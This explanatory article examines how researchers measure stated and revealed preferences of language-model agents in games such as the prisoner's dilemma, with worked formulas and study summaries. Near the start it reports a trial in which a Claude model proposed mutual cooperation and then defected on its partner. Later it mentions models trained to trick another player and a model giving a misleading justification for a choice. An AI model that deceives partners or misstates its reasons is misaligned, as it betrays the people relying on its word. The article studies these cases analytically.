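# Stated and revealed preferences of language-model agents in multi-agent games

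## What do stated and revealed preferences mean for a language-model agent in a game?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions as well as writing text. Developers let such agents negotiate, share resources and work alongside other agents, and researchers study them in small games whose rules fix what each player gets from every combination of moves. An agent's stated preference is what it says it wants or values when asked, and its revealed preference is what researchers infer it wants from its moves. The two often disagree, and it is harder to establish why they disagree than to show that they do.

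In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) paired copies of the same model in a prisoner's dilemma, where two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. They told both copies how the last round had supposedly gone, let each send an apology, showed both messages to both players, and then asked for the next move. In trial 612, one copy of Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, had gained at its partner's expense in the scripted last round. That copy apologised, said it wanted to repair trust, and proposed that both choose Option B, the cooperative option, "for mutual benefit". It then defected by choosing Option A, while its partner cooperated and received the heaviest penalty in the game. Deceit is the obvious explanation, but the messages are consistent with others.

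### Payoff and utility

Ufeoshi and colleagues scored their game in penalties. Many studies use points instead, with the values that *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) calls canonical:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is its partner's. The agent earns more by defecting whatever its partner does. It gets 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both players defect for this reason, they get 1 point each, when they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated.

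These numbers are payoffs, meaning the points, tokens or money that the rules give each player. Utility is a different quantity. It represents how much an agent values an outcome, and it includes any concern the agent has for others. The payoffs stand in the rules for anyone to read, while the utilities do not, and one set of payoffs is compatible with very different utilities. Suppose one agent cares only about its own points, another counts its partner's points as heavily as its own, and another cares only about its lead over the partner:

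| Outcome for the agent | Own points only | Both players' points | Lead over partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Agent defects alone | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Agent cooperates alone | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cares only about its own points does best to defect. An agent that wants to be ahead of its partner also does best to defect, but unlike the first agent, it has no reason to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, because both leave the players level. An agent that counts both players' points does best to cooperate whatever its partner does (the total is 6 rather than 5 if the partner cooperates, and 5 rather than 2 if the partner defects), so it faces no dilemma.

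Writing points into a prompt does not settle which of these agents a researcher is dealing with. The model cannot spend the points. The number 5 is only text, and how the model responds to it depends on its training and on the surrounding instructions, which vary a lot. The prompt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) contains the table above and tells the agent to maximise its total score. *Skill Issue* (2026) uses the same table over ten rounds, but the player with the higher cumulative score wins. If both players cooperate in all ten rounds, each gets 30 points, which is a respectable total under the first instruction but only a draw under the second.

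In this field, a preference is a pattern that predicts choices, and words like "wants" and "values" should be read in that limited sense. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "preference" for a disposition to choose one thing over another, to avoid the question of whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure. If an agent reliably picks equal splits, we can predict its next choice, but this doesn't show whether an unequal split bothers it. An agent's choices may also lack a pattern. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) applies a similar standard to beliefs. It holds that attributing beliefs to a model is useful if its actions are coherent enough for the beliefs to predict its behaviour, but that beliefs can't be reconstructed from incoherent actions.

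### The economists' distinction and its looser descendants

The terms "stated preferences" and "revealed preferences" come from economics. In the 1930s and 1940s, Paul Samuelson proposed inferring people's preferences from their purchases. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the one they bought. Where no market exists, as with a cleaner lake, economists survey people about what they value, and the answers are stated preferences. People's stated and revealed preferences differ systematically. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, give the usual explanation that statements lean towards ideals and socially desirable answers, while choices have to respect constraints and trade-offs. In a game, choices also depend on guesses about other players, because a player's result depends on their moves too, whereas a shopper's purchase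 alone determines what the shopper takes home.

Research on language models has adopted both terms and broadened their meaning. For Gu and colleagues, a stated preference is a model's answer about a general principle, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. A revealed preference is the model's choice in a described scene, such as one in which it controls a car that will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves into someone else. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, make much the same distinction, between abstract comparisons of two values and choices in written dilemmas. Wang and colleagues object that such choices reveal nothing, because the car is imaginary and the model faces no consequences. In their experiments, 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to start the one they chose.

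The objection is reasonable, and it also applies to games. A move in a prisoner's dilemma helps determine the partner's score and may change what the partner does next. But the points can't be exchanged for anything, so a strict reader could call the whole game hypothetical. It seems more useful to keep "revealed" for preferences inferred from moves in the game itself, and to use "elicited" for preferences inferred from choices in short tests outside the game, such as dividing money between two people. Papers differ in whether they call such tests "stated" or "revealed", which makes their headline results hard to compare.

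### Four things that pass for stated preferences

At least four kinds of output are called "stated" preferences or used as proxies for them, but only two are direct evidence of a preference.

| What the agent produces | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A general attitude | "Fairness matters more to me than winning" | Stated preference |
| A choice in a test outside the game | It splits 100 tokens evenly with a stranger | Elicited preference |
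| An announced intention | "I will cooperate next round" | Not a preference; possibly a tactic |
| A reported belief | "My partner will probably defect" | Not a preference; a claim about the partner |

General attitudes are preferences, but imprecise ones. An agent that says fairness is important has not said how many points it would give up for an equal split. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared 25 models' agreement with preference statements to their behaviour in scenarios built from those statements, and found that the self-reports predicted behaviour poorly. But in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), self-reports matched behaviour about as well as people's intentions match their behaviour, provided that the questionnaire was fine-grained and given in the same session as the task. When the questionnaire was given in a separate session,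 the match weakened, and for some tasks it disappeared.

Choices in tests outside a game carry more information, because each one forces a trade-off. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted rankings predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, so these are real preferences by the standard of prediction. But they describe what a model picks when offered a pair, and the same paper reports a gap between such utilities and the models' behaviour. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that trade-offs estimated from choices with uncertain outcomes described models' later actions substantially better than the models' own statements did.

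An announced intention is different because it is itself a move in the game. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents write a private plan, publish an announcement, and then act. The announcements were not binding and did not directly affect payoffs. A selfish agent might announce cooperation to get its partner to cooperate, and a generous one because it means to cooperate, so the announcement alone cannot distinguish them. The private plan is not a reliable guide to the agent's real aims either. Shi and colleagues note that it is also generated text and may not reflect the computation that produces the action.

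A belief is the probability an agent assigns to what others will do or to a hidden fact of the game. Expecting a partner to defect can change an agent's move without showing what the agent would like its partner to do.

This sorting changes the interpretation of trial 612. Nobody had asked the agent what it wanted. Its message was mainly a proposal for the next round, with a phrase about mutual benefit, and its stated reason was a label it picked from a list of six. The trial therefore shows the agent failing to follow its own proposal, but it is weaker evidence that the agent's preferences contradict each other.

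### Default and assigned preferences

A preference can come from the model's training or from the prompt. A default preference is one the model shows without instructions about goals. An assigned preference is one the prompt tells it to have, through either an objective alone or a persona, which is a short description of a character to play. Researchers can easily mistake an assigned preference for a default one. For example, they might tell a model to maximise its score, see it defect and conclude that it is selfish, when their experiment measured how well it follows an instruction.

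Feng, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios*, divide the early literature into work on models' intrinsic preferences and work on whether models can adopt the preferences a prompt describes. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) did the second kind of work in *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* They used the dictator game, in which one player picks between two divisions of money and the other has to accept. They assigned models one of four preferences (equality, joint income, own income, or the other player's income) and checked whether the models' choices matched. For example, given a choice between $300 each and $500 for itself with $100 for the other player, an agent that prefers equality should choose the even split, and a self-interested agent should choose the uneven one.

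GPT-3, an outdated OpenAI model, chose correctly in all 30 trials when told to favour its own income, but in only 1 of 30 when told to favour the other player's. GPT-4 got all 30 right. In the case that Fan and colleagues examined, GPT-3 had confused the numbers, so its failures were at least partly errors of arithmetic, although they look like selfishness if one reads only the choices.

Assigned and default preferences also raise different worries. If a user tells an agent what to care about and its moves don't follow that instruction, the agent represents the user poorly. A default preference involves no such instruction, so the worry is that the model's statements about itself may not help predict what it will do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) studies assigned preferences on a larger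 scale, using 24 persona profiles that vary how much the agent should care about its own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment.

### The three kinds of game

In a social dilemma, each player gains by giving less or taking more, but everyone is worse off when all of them do so. The prisoner's dilemma is the two-player version. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* uses a public goods game in which four agents each receive 20 points a round. Each point an agent contributes to the common pool returns 0.4 points to every agent, including the contributor, so the group gets back 1.6 points but the contributor gets back only 0.4.

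A coordination game rewards players for matching each other. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Bach or Stravinsky as a game in which both players would rather choose the same option than different ones, but disagree about which. Other coordination games don't involve this disagreement. For example, when paired agents must agree on a name for something, any name works if everybody uses it.

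In bargaining games, players divide a sum or agree on a price, usually by talking. A buyer wants to pay less than a fixed budget, and a seller wants more than the cost of the goods. When the budget exceeds the cost, both do better with any price in between than with no deal, but they prefer different prices. In all of these games, a breakdown can look the same to an observer whether the agents wanted different things, faced bad incentives or failed to coordinate.

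### Why one move fits several explanations

A move depends on what the agent values, what it believes, and how well it turns those values and beliefs into a choice. This last factor includes choice precision, which is how reliably the agent picks the option with the highest utility. When precision is low, choices are noisy, so a single move is weak evidence of what the agent values. Framing (the wording, labels, order, language or story used to present a game with given payoffs) can affect all three factors.

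Trial 612 supports each kind of explanation. One explanation, based on preferences, is that the agent may have wanted the lowest penalty for itself and used the apology as bait.

The agent may also have expected its partner to defect. Before moving, it saw a message from the partner proposing that both choose Option A. If the partner chose A, the agent would receive 10 penalty points for choosing Option B and 6 or 8 for choosing A, depending on the version of the game. An agent that sincerely hoped for mutual cooperation, but would not carry the whole penalty alone, could therefore have chosen A. The partner actually chose B, so each player ended up on the option the other had proposed, as would happen if both had given way.

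The agent may also have lost track of the labels. In trial 2884 of the same experiment, two copies of Claude Opus 4.8 agreed to "cooperate" by choosing Option A, which was the defecting option, and then both chose it. Their moves matched their words, but they had described the game wrongly. Finally, the researchers ran the model with some randomness in its output, so the same prompt might have produced the other move on another run.

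Ufeoshi and colleagues list inaccurate description, inconsistent selection of actions and strategic communication as possible causes of such mismatches, and warn that selected exchanges cannot show how common each cause is. Abels and colleagues say more generally that cooperation may come from concern for the other player, from expecting the favour to be returned, or from a wrong model of the opponent, and that apparent selfishness may come from planning only one step ahead.

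Claims that an agent's preferences have changed are ambiguous in the same way. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 leaned towards fairness at first, then retaliated after a betrayal. They interpret this as a belief reshaping a preference. But an agent could have played the same way if its preferences had stayed fixed and it had only learned to expect defection.

Testing the agent in a condition where these explanations predict different moves would help separate them. Collecting more moves of the same kind would not, even with a formal method for inferring utilities from them. If the researchers in trial 612 had told the agent that its partner was certain to choose Option B, a mistaken guess about the partner could not have explained a defection. Confusion over the labels still could have, and ruling that out would take a separate check that the agent knew which penalties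 followed from which option.

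## How is an agent asked what it wants, and how much does the method change the answer?

Had the researchers in trial 612 asked the agent what it wanted, the answer would have depended partly on the form of the question. Take the four-player public goods game described above. A researcher could ask an agent about it in at least four ways:

| Format | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Open question | "What would you like to happen in this game?" |
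| Rating scale | "How much do you care about the other players' points, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (as much as your own)?" |
| Forced choice | "Which matters more to you here: A, your own total, or B, an equal result for all four players? Answer A or B." |
| Expanded choice | The same question, with "C, both equally" and "D, it depends" added |

### What each format leaves out

An open question lets an agent raise concerns that the researcher didn't think of. But someone has to sort the replies into categories, and an agent can avoid the trade-off. An agent that says "I'd like everyone to do well" could contribute all 20 points or none. Wang and colleagues used open answers only to create one group of tasks. They let models write whatever they preferred, worked backwards to questions that would produce similar texts, and then had models choose between such questions.

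Ratings are easier to score, but nothing stops an agent from rating its own points, fairness and the group's total all at 90. Models also seem to produce ratings somewhat differently from choices. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a character to play and studied how changing one trait, such as appetite for risk, shifted answers about unrelated things, such as colours. An edit to the models' internal activations removed 56–86% of the unwanted shift in seven-point ratings but only 13–31% in two-way choices. A researcher who wants to predict an agent's choices should therefore probably ask it to choose between options.

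A forced choice does impose a trade-off, but it introduces some new distortions. Wang and colleagues found that several models strongly favoured an option because of its position, so they had to randomise the order and estimate the bias separately. Forced choice also hides indifference, which matters a lot in games. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that counts both players' points equally is indifferent between exploiting its partner and being exploited, while one that cares only about its lead over its partner is indifferent between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. These ties help distinguish the two agents, but a forced choice makes them look like preferences.

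Researchers disagree about how much the method of asking changes a model's answers. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews the conflicting results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' survey answers move towards uniform randomness after a correction for the order and labels of the options. Kabir and colleagues found that cultural effects get stronger without closed options, while Moore and colleagues found models fairly consistent across multiple-choice and open formats.

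*The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) provides the most reassuring evidence that answers stay similar when the question is varied. It asked four models what they would improve about themselves and varied the question in three ways. Only 26 of 384 comparisons showed a significant shift, though the test can miss small shifts. Of those 26, 16 came from asking about another AI assistant instead of the model itself. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, gave pride a score of 17.7 for itself and 37.1 for another assistant. A study should therefore not treat "What do you want from this game?" and "What should an agent in this game want?" as paraphrases.

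### What happens when neutral answers are allowed

Mahajan and colleagues tested the effect of the answer options directly in 24 models. To get a stated order of 16 values, such as privacy, truthfulness and creativity, they asked each model which value in every pair should take priority, using five wordings. To get a revealed order, they had the models choose between two actions in each of 3,000 written dilemmas. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other, and they ranked the values by Elo score, a rating used in chess.

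To compare the orders, Mahajan and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly reversed ones. For n items without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. With four items, this simplifies to 1 − Σd²/10. Here is an invented example:

| Value | Stated rank | Revealed rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
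| Fairness | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Honesty | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Group total | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Own score | 4 | 1 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 12, so ρ is −0.2. Only the agent's own score has moved; fairness, honesty and the group total are still in the same order. If the agent had swapped just fairness and honesty, ρ would have been 0.8. The coefficient measures how much two orders disagree, but it doesn't show which disagreement matters, and in a social dilemma the position of "own score" might determine every move.

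Mahajan and colleagues compared three protocols. "Neutral" here covers both "equal" and "it depends", and they dropped all neutral answers before computing the orders.

| Stated preferences | Choices in dilemmas | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral allowed | Forced | Much higher in general; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral allowed | Neutral allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

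When allowed to answer the abstract questions neutrally, the models did so in 48.2% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model. Forcing a choice therefore often produces a ranking of values that the model wouldn't give if neutral answers were allowed.

Mahajan and colleagues conclude that neutral options filter out weak preferences, leaving an order that better reflects what the model does. That is plausible, but the rise from 0.2 to 0.7 is partly a selection effect, because discarding the comparisons on which a model wouldn't commit itself should make the rest easier to predict. Under the last protocol, some models gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas, so their revealed orders rest on the few decisive choices that remain. The near-zero correlation there is weak evidence that a model acts against its values.

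The protocol can change conclusions about which models are consistent. Among the 16 models with a score on a general capability index, more capable models had a smaller gap between their stated and revealed preference orders, but only under the middle of the three protocols (ρ = 0.58).

Under every protocol, Mahajan and colleagues took the model's most probable output. This removes random variation but hides the strength of preferences, because a model with a 51% chance of choosing privacy gets the same record as one with a 99% chance. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by restricting the answer to a single token, the unit of text a model produces at each step, and reading the probability of each option. Where those probabilities aren't available, researchers have to estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly.

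Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's own stated ranking into its prompt, with an instruction to follow the higher-ranked value in any conflict. A few small models became more consistent, but many others, including all the Claude models, became less consistent. The paper cites earlier work by Liu and colleagues that improved alignment by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six, so a list of 16 may be too long to work as an instruction. The intervention also turns a default preference into an assigned one, and its failure might only show that the models applied the instruction badly.

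### What carries over from dilemmas to games

Mahajan and colleagues used written dilemmas in which no other player responded and beliefs about a partner played no role. The correlations of 0.2 and 0.7 are therefore not estimates of how well a questionnaire predicts play in games.

The lesson about answer options does apply to games. A prisoner's dilemma requires every player to make a move, so no player can choose "it depends". A researcher can therefore change the options only when asking for stated preferences, which makes the middle protocol the closest match. "It depends" also has an obvious meaning in a game, because whether an agent wants to cooperate may depend on what its partner will do. The researcher can then ask what the agent would do if its partner were certain to cooperate, and what it would do if its partner were certain to defect.

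An agent with no stated preference may still choose in ways that depend on its other traits, rather than at random. Ren and colleagues told models that their character had no colour preference, then switched the character from risk-averse to risk-seeking. They ran similar tests on other pairs of traits. Choices that should have stayed the same shifted noticeably in 37.7% to 76.3% of 477 test cases, depending on the model. When the prompt gave a definite preference instead, at most 3.6% shifted. The models could usually report the neutral instruction correctly even as their choices shifted.

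Ren and colleagues found that, in a simulated investment task, swapping randomly assigned brochure colours between two funds changed the measured effect of the character's risk appetite by 25.5 percentage points. Adding an "indifferent" option did not reliably fix this. It either left the shift in place or, in one model, removed most of the response to the trait they wanted to vary. These preferences were all assigned, but an agent whose prompt makes it indifferent to its partner's score could have the same problem, since it still has to pick a move.

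### Measuring the gap from forced choices

Gu and colleagues used forced choices to measure both stated and revealed preferences. They asked 23 general questions in 11 wordings each, then varied one feature at a time in concrete scenes, such as the number of people at risk or the sex of the person choosing. If a model favours pay by contribution in 9 of 11 general questions and in 5 of 10 scenes, the simplest measure of the gap is the difference between the two shares, 0.818 − 0.5 = 0.318.

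Their other measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D = Σ pᵢ log₁₀(pᵢ / (qᵢ + 0.001)).

Here pᵢ is the share of scenes in which the model follows principle i, and qᵢ is the share of general questions in which it endorses that principle. The example gives 0.11. The simple difference averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, two models from early 2025, but the divergence averaged 0.697 for GPT-4.1 and 0.424 for Gemini. Gu and colleagues take GPT-4.1's larger divergence as a sign of deeper changes in the model's internal reasoning.

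That interpretation is hard to accept, because both measures use the same counts of answers. The divergence grows steeply when a model follows a principle it never endorsed in the general questions while responding to the scenes. In that case, the constant 0.001, which prevents division by zero, limits the result to 3. GPT-4.1 scored exactly 3.000 on one question about reciprocity. The simple difference is easier to interpret.

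Questionnaires in general have two further problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral replies to 84% of the general questions even though it was told to pick one of two answers, so Gu and colleagues left it out of the comparison. Some of the general questions were also not about the model's preferences. For example, one question about choosing partners was "Do you think people prioritize physical attractiveness over financial success". The answer is a belief about people, and a model can say yes without sharing the priority.

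### How asking can change the play

Gu and colleagues recommend a new chat for every prompt, because a model that can see its earlier answer tends to stay consistent with it. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured this kind of influence in 22 open-weight models. For 3,600 pairs of questions, he inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's own answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured how much that changed the odds of a "Yes" to the other, such as whether chess is physically demanding.

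The earlier answer changed the later one, but didn't always make the two more consistent. Armstrong isolated and artificially strengthened the internal signal that the first answer leaves behind. In three models without chat training, this pushed the second answer in the opposite direction from the first for at most 21% of questions. In the chat-trained versions of the same models, it did so for 14% to 49%. We therefore can't correct for the effect of asking by assuming that it makes agents act consistently with their answers. An agent that has just called fairness important may or may not contribute more. Armstrong used survey questions, so the size of the effect in games is unknown.

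*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* finds that self-reports match behaviour better when the questionnaire and the task share a session. The model may report more accurately because it answers in the same context in which it acts. But the questionnaire may also have changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict, and we can't distinguish these explanations from the better match alone.

Asking an agent about its beliefs can also change how it plays. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a technique called social chain-of-thought, in which the model must predict its opponent's move before choosing its own. Its designers wanted models to act on their understanding of other players. A researcher who asks "What will your partner do?" before each round, just to record the agent's belief, is giving nearly the same prompt and may also change the agent's moves.

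Asking an agent what it wants after the game avoids influencing its moves but makes its answer less reliable, because the agent can read its own record and describe someone who would have played that way. It may also give a respectable reason that had little to do with its choice. In one of Gu and colleagues' scenes, GPT chose the more attractive partner when playing a man called Peter and the richer one when playing a woman called Kate. When asked to justify Kate's choice, it talked about compatibility and didn't mention her sex, the only thing that had changed.

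A language-model agent's memory of a game is usually just the text of the conversation. A researcher can therefore do something that isn't possible with human subjects: copy the transcript after any round, ask the question in the copy, and let the original game continue without it. The answer still reflects everything that has happened so far, but it can't influence the remaining moves.

### Can an agent report its own dispositions?

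Better questions won't help if models have no usable information about how they behave. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further) on examples of a behaviour, such as taking risky gambles. The models could report that they were risk-seeking, even though nothing in the later conversation mentioned that training. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) builds on this experiment.

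*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of test, with questions like "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" After a very small modification to one layer, 100% of answers were accurate for a model trained on gambles, 85% for a model trained to write insecure code, and 56% to 66% for models trained to trick another player into saying a secret word. The internal direction behind accurate reports in one domain had almost no effect in another, so a model that correctly describes its appetite for risk may still be wrong about its concern for fairness.

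Plunkett and colleagues set a harder test by asking models to report the size of their preferences. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices by 100 invented characters, each of whom gave random weights to five features of a product, such as the ceiling height of a flat. The training data never included the weights. In separate conversations, the models then reported how heavily they weighted each feature. These reports correlated with the weights inferred from the models' choices at 0.54 and 0.50, where 1 would be perfect. For versions without this training, the two barely correlated.

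For characters that were not in the training data, the correlations rose from 0.46 and 0.40 to 0.71 and 0.70 after the models practised accurate reporting on other cases. This suggests that training can improve self-reports, but it doesn't establish that models look inward. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning simply installs a matching self-description along with the behaviour. *Looking Inward* (2024) offers some support for the view that models do look inward, since models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data.

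In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested language models without any special training. The models chose between options such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and named the attribute that had mattered most. A statistical model fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones. But the language models named the attribute that best explained their choice only 61.0% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

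Some of these mismatches were close calls between two attributes, but the rest were more serious. Mismatches were much rarer when one attribute clearly dominated. In 314 cases of disagreement, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute from the description and asked again. Removing the attribute inferred from behaviour changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. Self-reports therefore contain real information about dispositions, but when they conflict with a well-fitted pattern of choices, the choices are the better guide. None of these experiments involved a partner whose moves the model had to anticipate.

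### A protocol for games

For a game with two players and two moves, the most useful questions are about outcomes. The four outcomes make six pairs to compare. For the prisoner's dilemma, one question would be: "Which would you rather have happen? A, you both get 3 points. B, you get 5 and your partner gets 0. C, no preference. D, it depends." An agent that answers D should be asked what it depends on. The answers can be compared with the utilities in the previous section, where each type of agent ranks the four outcomes differently. Expectations about the partner need a separate question in a separate copy of the conversation. An open question can come last, in case the agent has concerns that the options don't cover. Money-division tests can supplement these questions, though how well they predict play is a separate question.

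Varying the wording of a question matters more than repeating it, because asking 100 times in one wording would give a precise estimate for that wording only. Mahajan and colleagues used five wordings and Gu and colleagues used eleven, while Freedman and Toni used four layouts with three samples of each. Five wordings, two orders of the options and ten samples of each version would give 100 answers per pair, or 600 for all six pairs. If the answers are independent and split evenly, the margin of error for 100 answers is about 10 percentage points, compared with about 22 points for 20 answers.

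The prompts should separate default preferences from assigned ones. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) randomises the order and labels of the options and varies the system prompt, but some of its prompts give the model a role, such as a professional comedian judging jokes. In a study of games, preferences expressed in such a role are assigned, and those results shouldn't be averaged with results from prompts that have no role. The paper's main claim is that several orderings predict a model's choices better than one, which is also a reason to publish the share of each answer, including neutral ones, instead of a single ranking.

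The same questions should then go to the agent in three contexts:

| Context | What the answers describe |
|---|---|
| A fresh conversation with the outcomes but no game | What the agent prefers when no move is at stake |
| A fresh conversation with the full rules, before any move | What it prefers in this game, before it has met a partner |
| Copies of the transcript after chosen rounds | What it prefers after experience with this partner |

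A researcher could also measure the effect of asking by running one set of games without questions and another in which the agent is asked what it wants, and answers in the main conversation, before its first move. If the agent's moves differ between the two sets, its answers can't count as independent evidence of what it would have wanted without the questions.

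## How can preferences be inferred from an agent's moves?

Researchers can infer what an agent values by finding the values that would explain its choices, instead of asking it what it wants. They first have to check that the choices are consistent enough to reflect any preferences. Then they need a formula for what the agent might value, along with assumptions about its beliefs and errors, because these also affect its moves.

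### Testing choices for consistency

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, had 176 students divide tokens between themselves and a stranger, and varied how many points a token was worth to each of them. Two of the budgets had 40 tokens. In one, a token was worth 3 points to a student who kept it and 1 point to the stranger if passed on. In the other, it was worth 1 point if kept and 3 if passed on. Here are invented choices by two agents facing these budgets:

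| | Token worth 3 if kept, 1 if passed | Token worth 1 if kept, 3 if passed | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | Keeps 20 tokens: 60 points for itself, 20 for the other | Keeps 30 tokens: 30 points each | Yes |
| **Agent B** | Keeps 5 tokens: 15 points for itself, 35 for the other | Keeps 35 tokens: 35 points for itself, 15 for the other | No |

When tokens were worth more to Agent A, it could have kept 10 tokens and both players would have earned 30 points. It instead chose 60 points for itself and 20 for the other player, so it seems to like that outcome at least as much as 30 each. Its choice of 30 each under the other budget doesn't contradict this, because it couldn't have earned 60 points there, and even keeping all 40 tokens would have earned it only 40.

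No utility function in which more points are better fits both of Agent B's choices. It first chose 15 points for itself and 35 for the other player, though it could have had 35 and 15 with tokens left over. It later chose 35 and 15 under a budget where passing was worth more. Under that budget, 15 and 35 would also have left tokens over, and B could have kept 28 tokens and passed 12. That would have earned 28 points for itself and 36 for the other player, which is more for both than the 15 and 35 it chose earlier.

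The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this test to any number of choices. If a chain of choices implies that an agent likes outcome X at least as much as outcome Y, the agent must never choose Y when it could have had X and still had some of its budget left. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts, Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function could have produced those choices.

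Passing the test doesn't show which utility function an agent has. An agent passes if it always keeps every token, always equalises points, or always gives every token to whoever gets more points from it. Andreoni and Miller found 40 students who fit the first pattern exactly, 25 who fit the second and 11 who fit the third.

An agent can also pass by chance, since one that divided these two budgets at random would contradict itself only about 1 time in 16. Andreoni and Miller therefore used eight budgets, and eleven in one session. In simulations, 78% of random choosers contradicted themselves with eight budgets and 95% did with eleven. Andreoni and Miller considered the violations of only three students serious.

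They measured how serious the contradictions were with an efficiency index, roughly the fraction to which the budgets would have to shrink for the contradictions to disappear. A score of 1 means there are no contradictions, or only ones that a tiny change would remove. Agent B scores 0.67 because each outcome it turned down would have cost two-thirds of its budget. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) tested an early GPT model in this way. In choices that affected another person, 81 of 100 runs had no contradictions, and the average score was 0.997, compared with 0.967 for human subjects.

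A program that always splits evenly would score 1 without weighing any options, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also warns that such results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the domain.

GARP is harder to use on moves in a game because no player controls the outcome alone. Inverse game theory infers players' utilities from how they play. But as *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) notes, many sets of utilities can explain the same stable outcome, including one in which every outcome is worth the same to everybody. Researchers therefore have to narrow down the possible utilities before they look at the moves.

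### A formula for concern about inequality

Studies of language models often use a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. For two players, it is

U = own payoff − α × (shortfall against the other player) − β × (lead over the other player).

The shortfall is zero when the agent is ahead, and the lead is zero when it is behind, so α measures how much the agent minds having less and β how much it minds having more. Economists often call α "envy" and β "guilt", and both are zero for a selfish agent.

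Applied to the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, with α = β = 0.6, the formula gives:

| Outcome for the agent | Payoffs (agent, partner) | Agent's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Agent defects alone | 5, 0 | 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2 |
| Agent cooperates alone | 0, 5 | 0 − 0.6 × 5 = −3 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1 |

This agent likes mutual cooperation best, but it may still defect. Let p be the probability it assigns to its partner cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3, and defecting is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. Cooperating is better only if p is greater than 0.8, so the agent will defect if it thinks its partner is 75% likely to cooperate.

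Even if we knew that an agent switches at exactly 0.8, we couldn't determine its α and β. An agent with α = 0 and β = 0.45, which doesn't mind being behind at all, has the same threshold as one with α = 0.2 and β = 0.5. To separate the two parameters, a researcher needs choices in which the agent can only end up ahead or only end up behind. For example, a choice between 3 points each and 5 for itself with 0 for its partner isolates β. An agent with this kind of utility should prefer the equal outcome only if β is above 0.4.

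### Separating selfishness, pessimism and noise

The formula so far assumes that the agent always picks the better option. The logit choice rule relaxes this assumption:

P(cooperate) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × (U of cooperating − U of defecting))).

Here λ is choice precision. At λ = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as λ grows it picks the better option more reliably. If the agent above believes that p = 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.9, so it should cooperate. It still defects about 38% of the time with a precision of 1, and about 8% of the time with a precision of 5.

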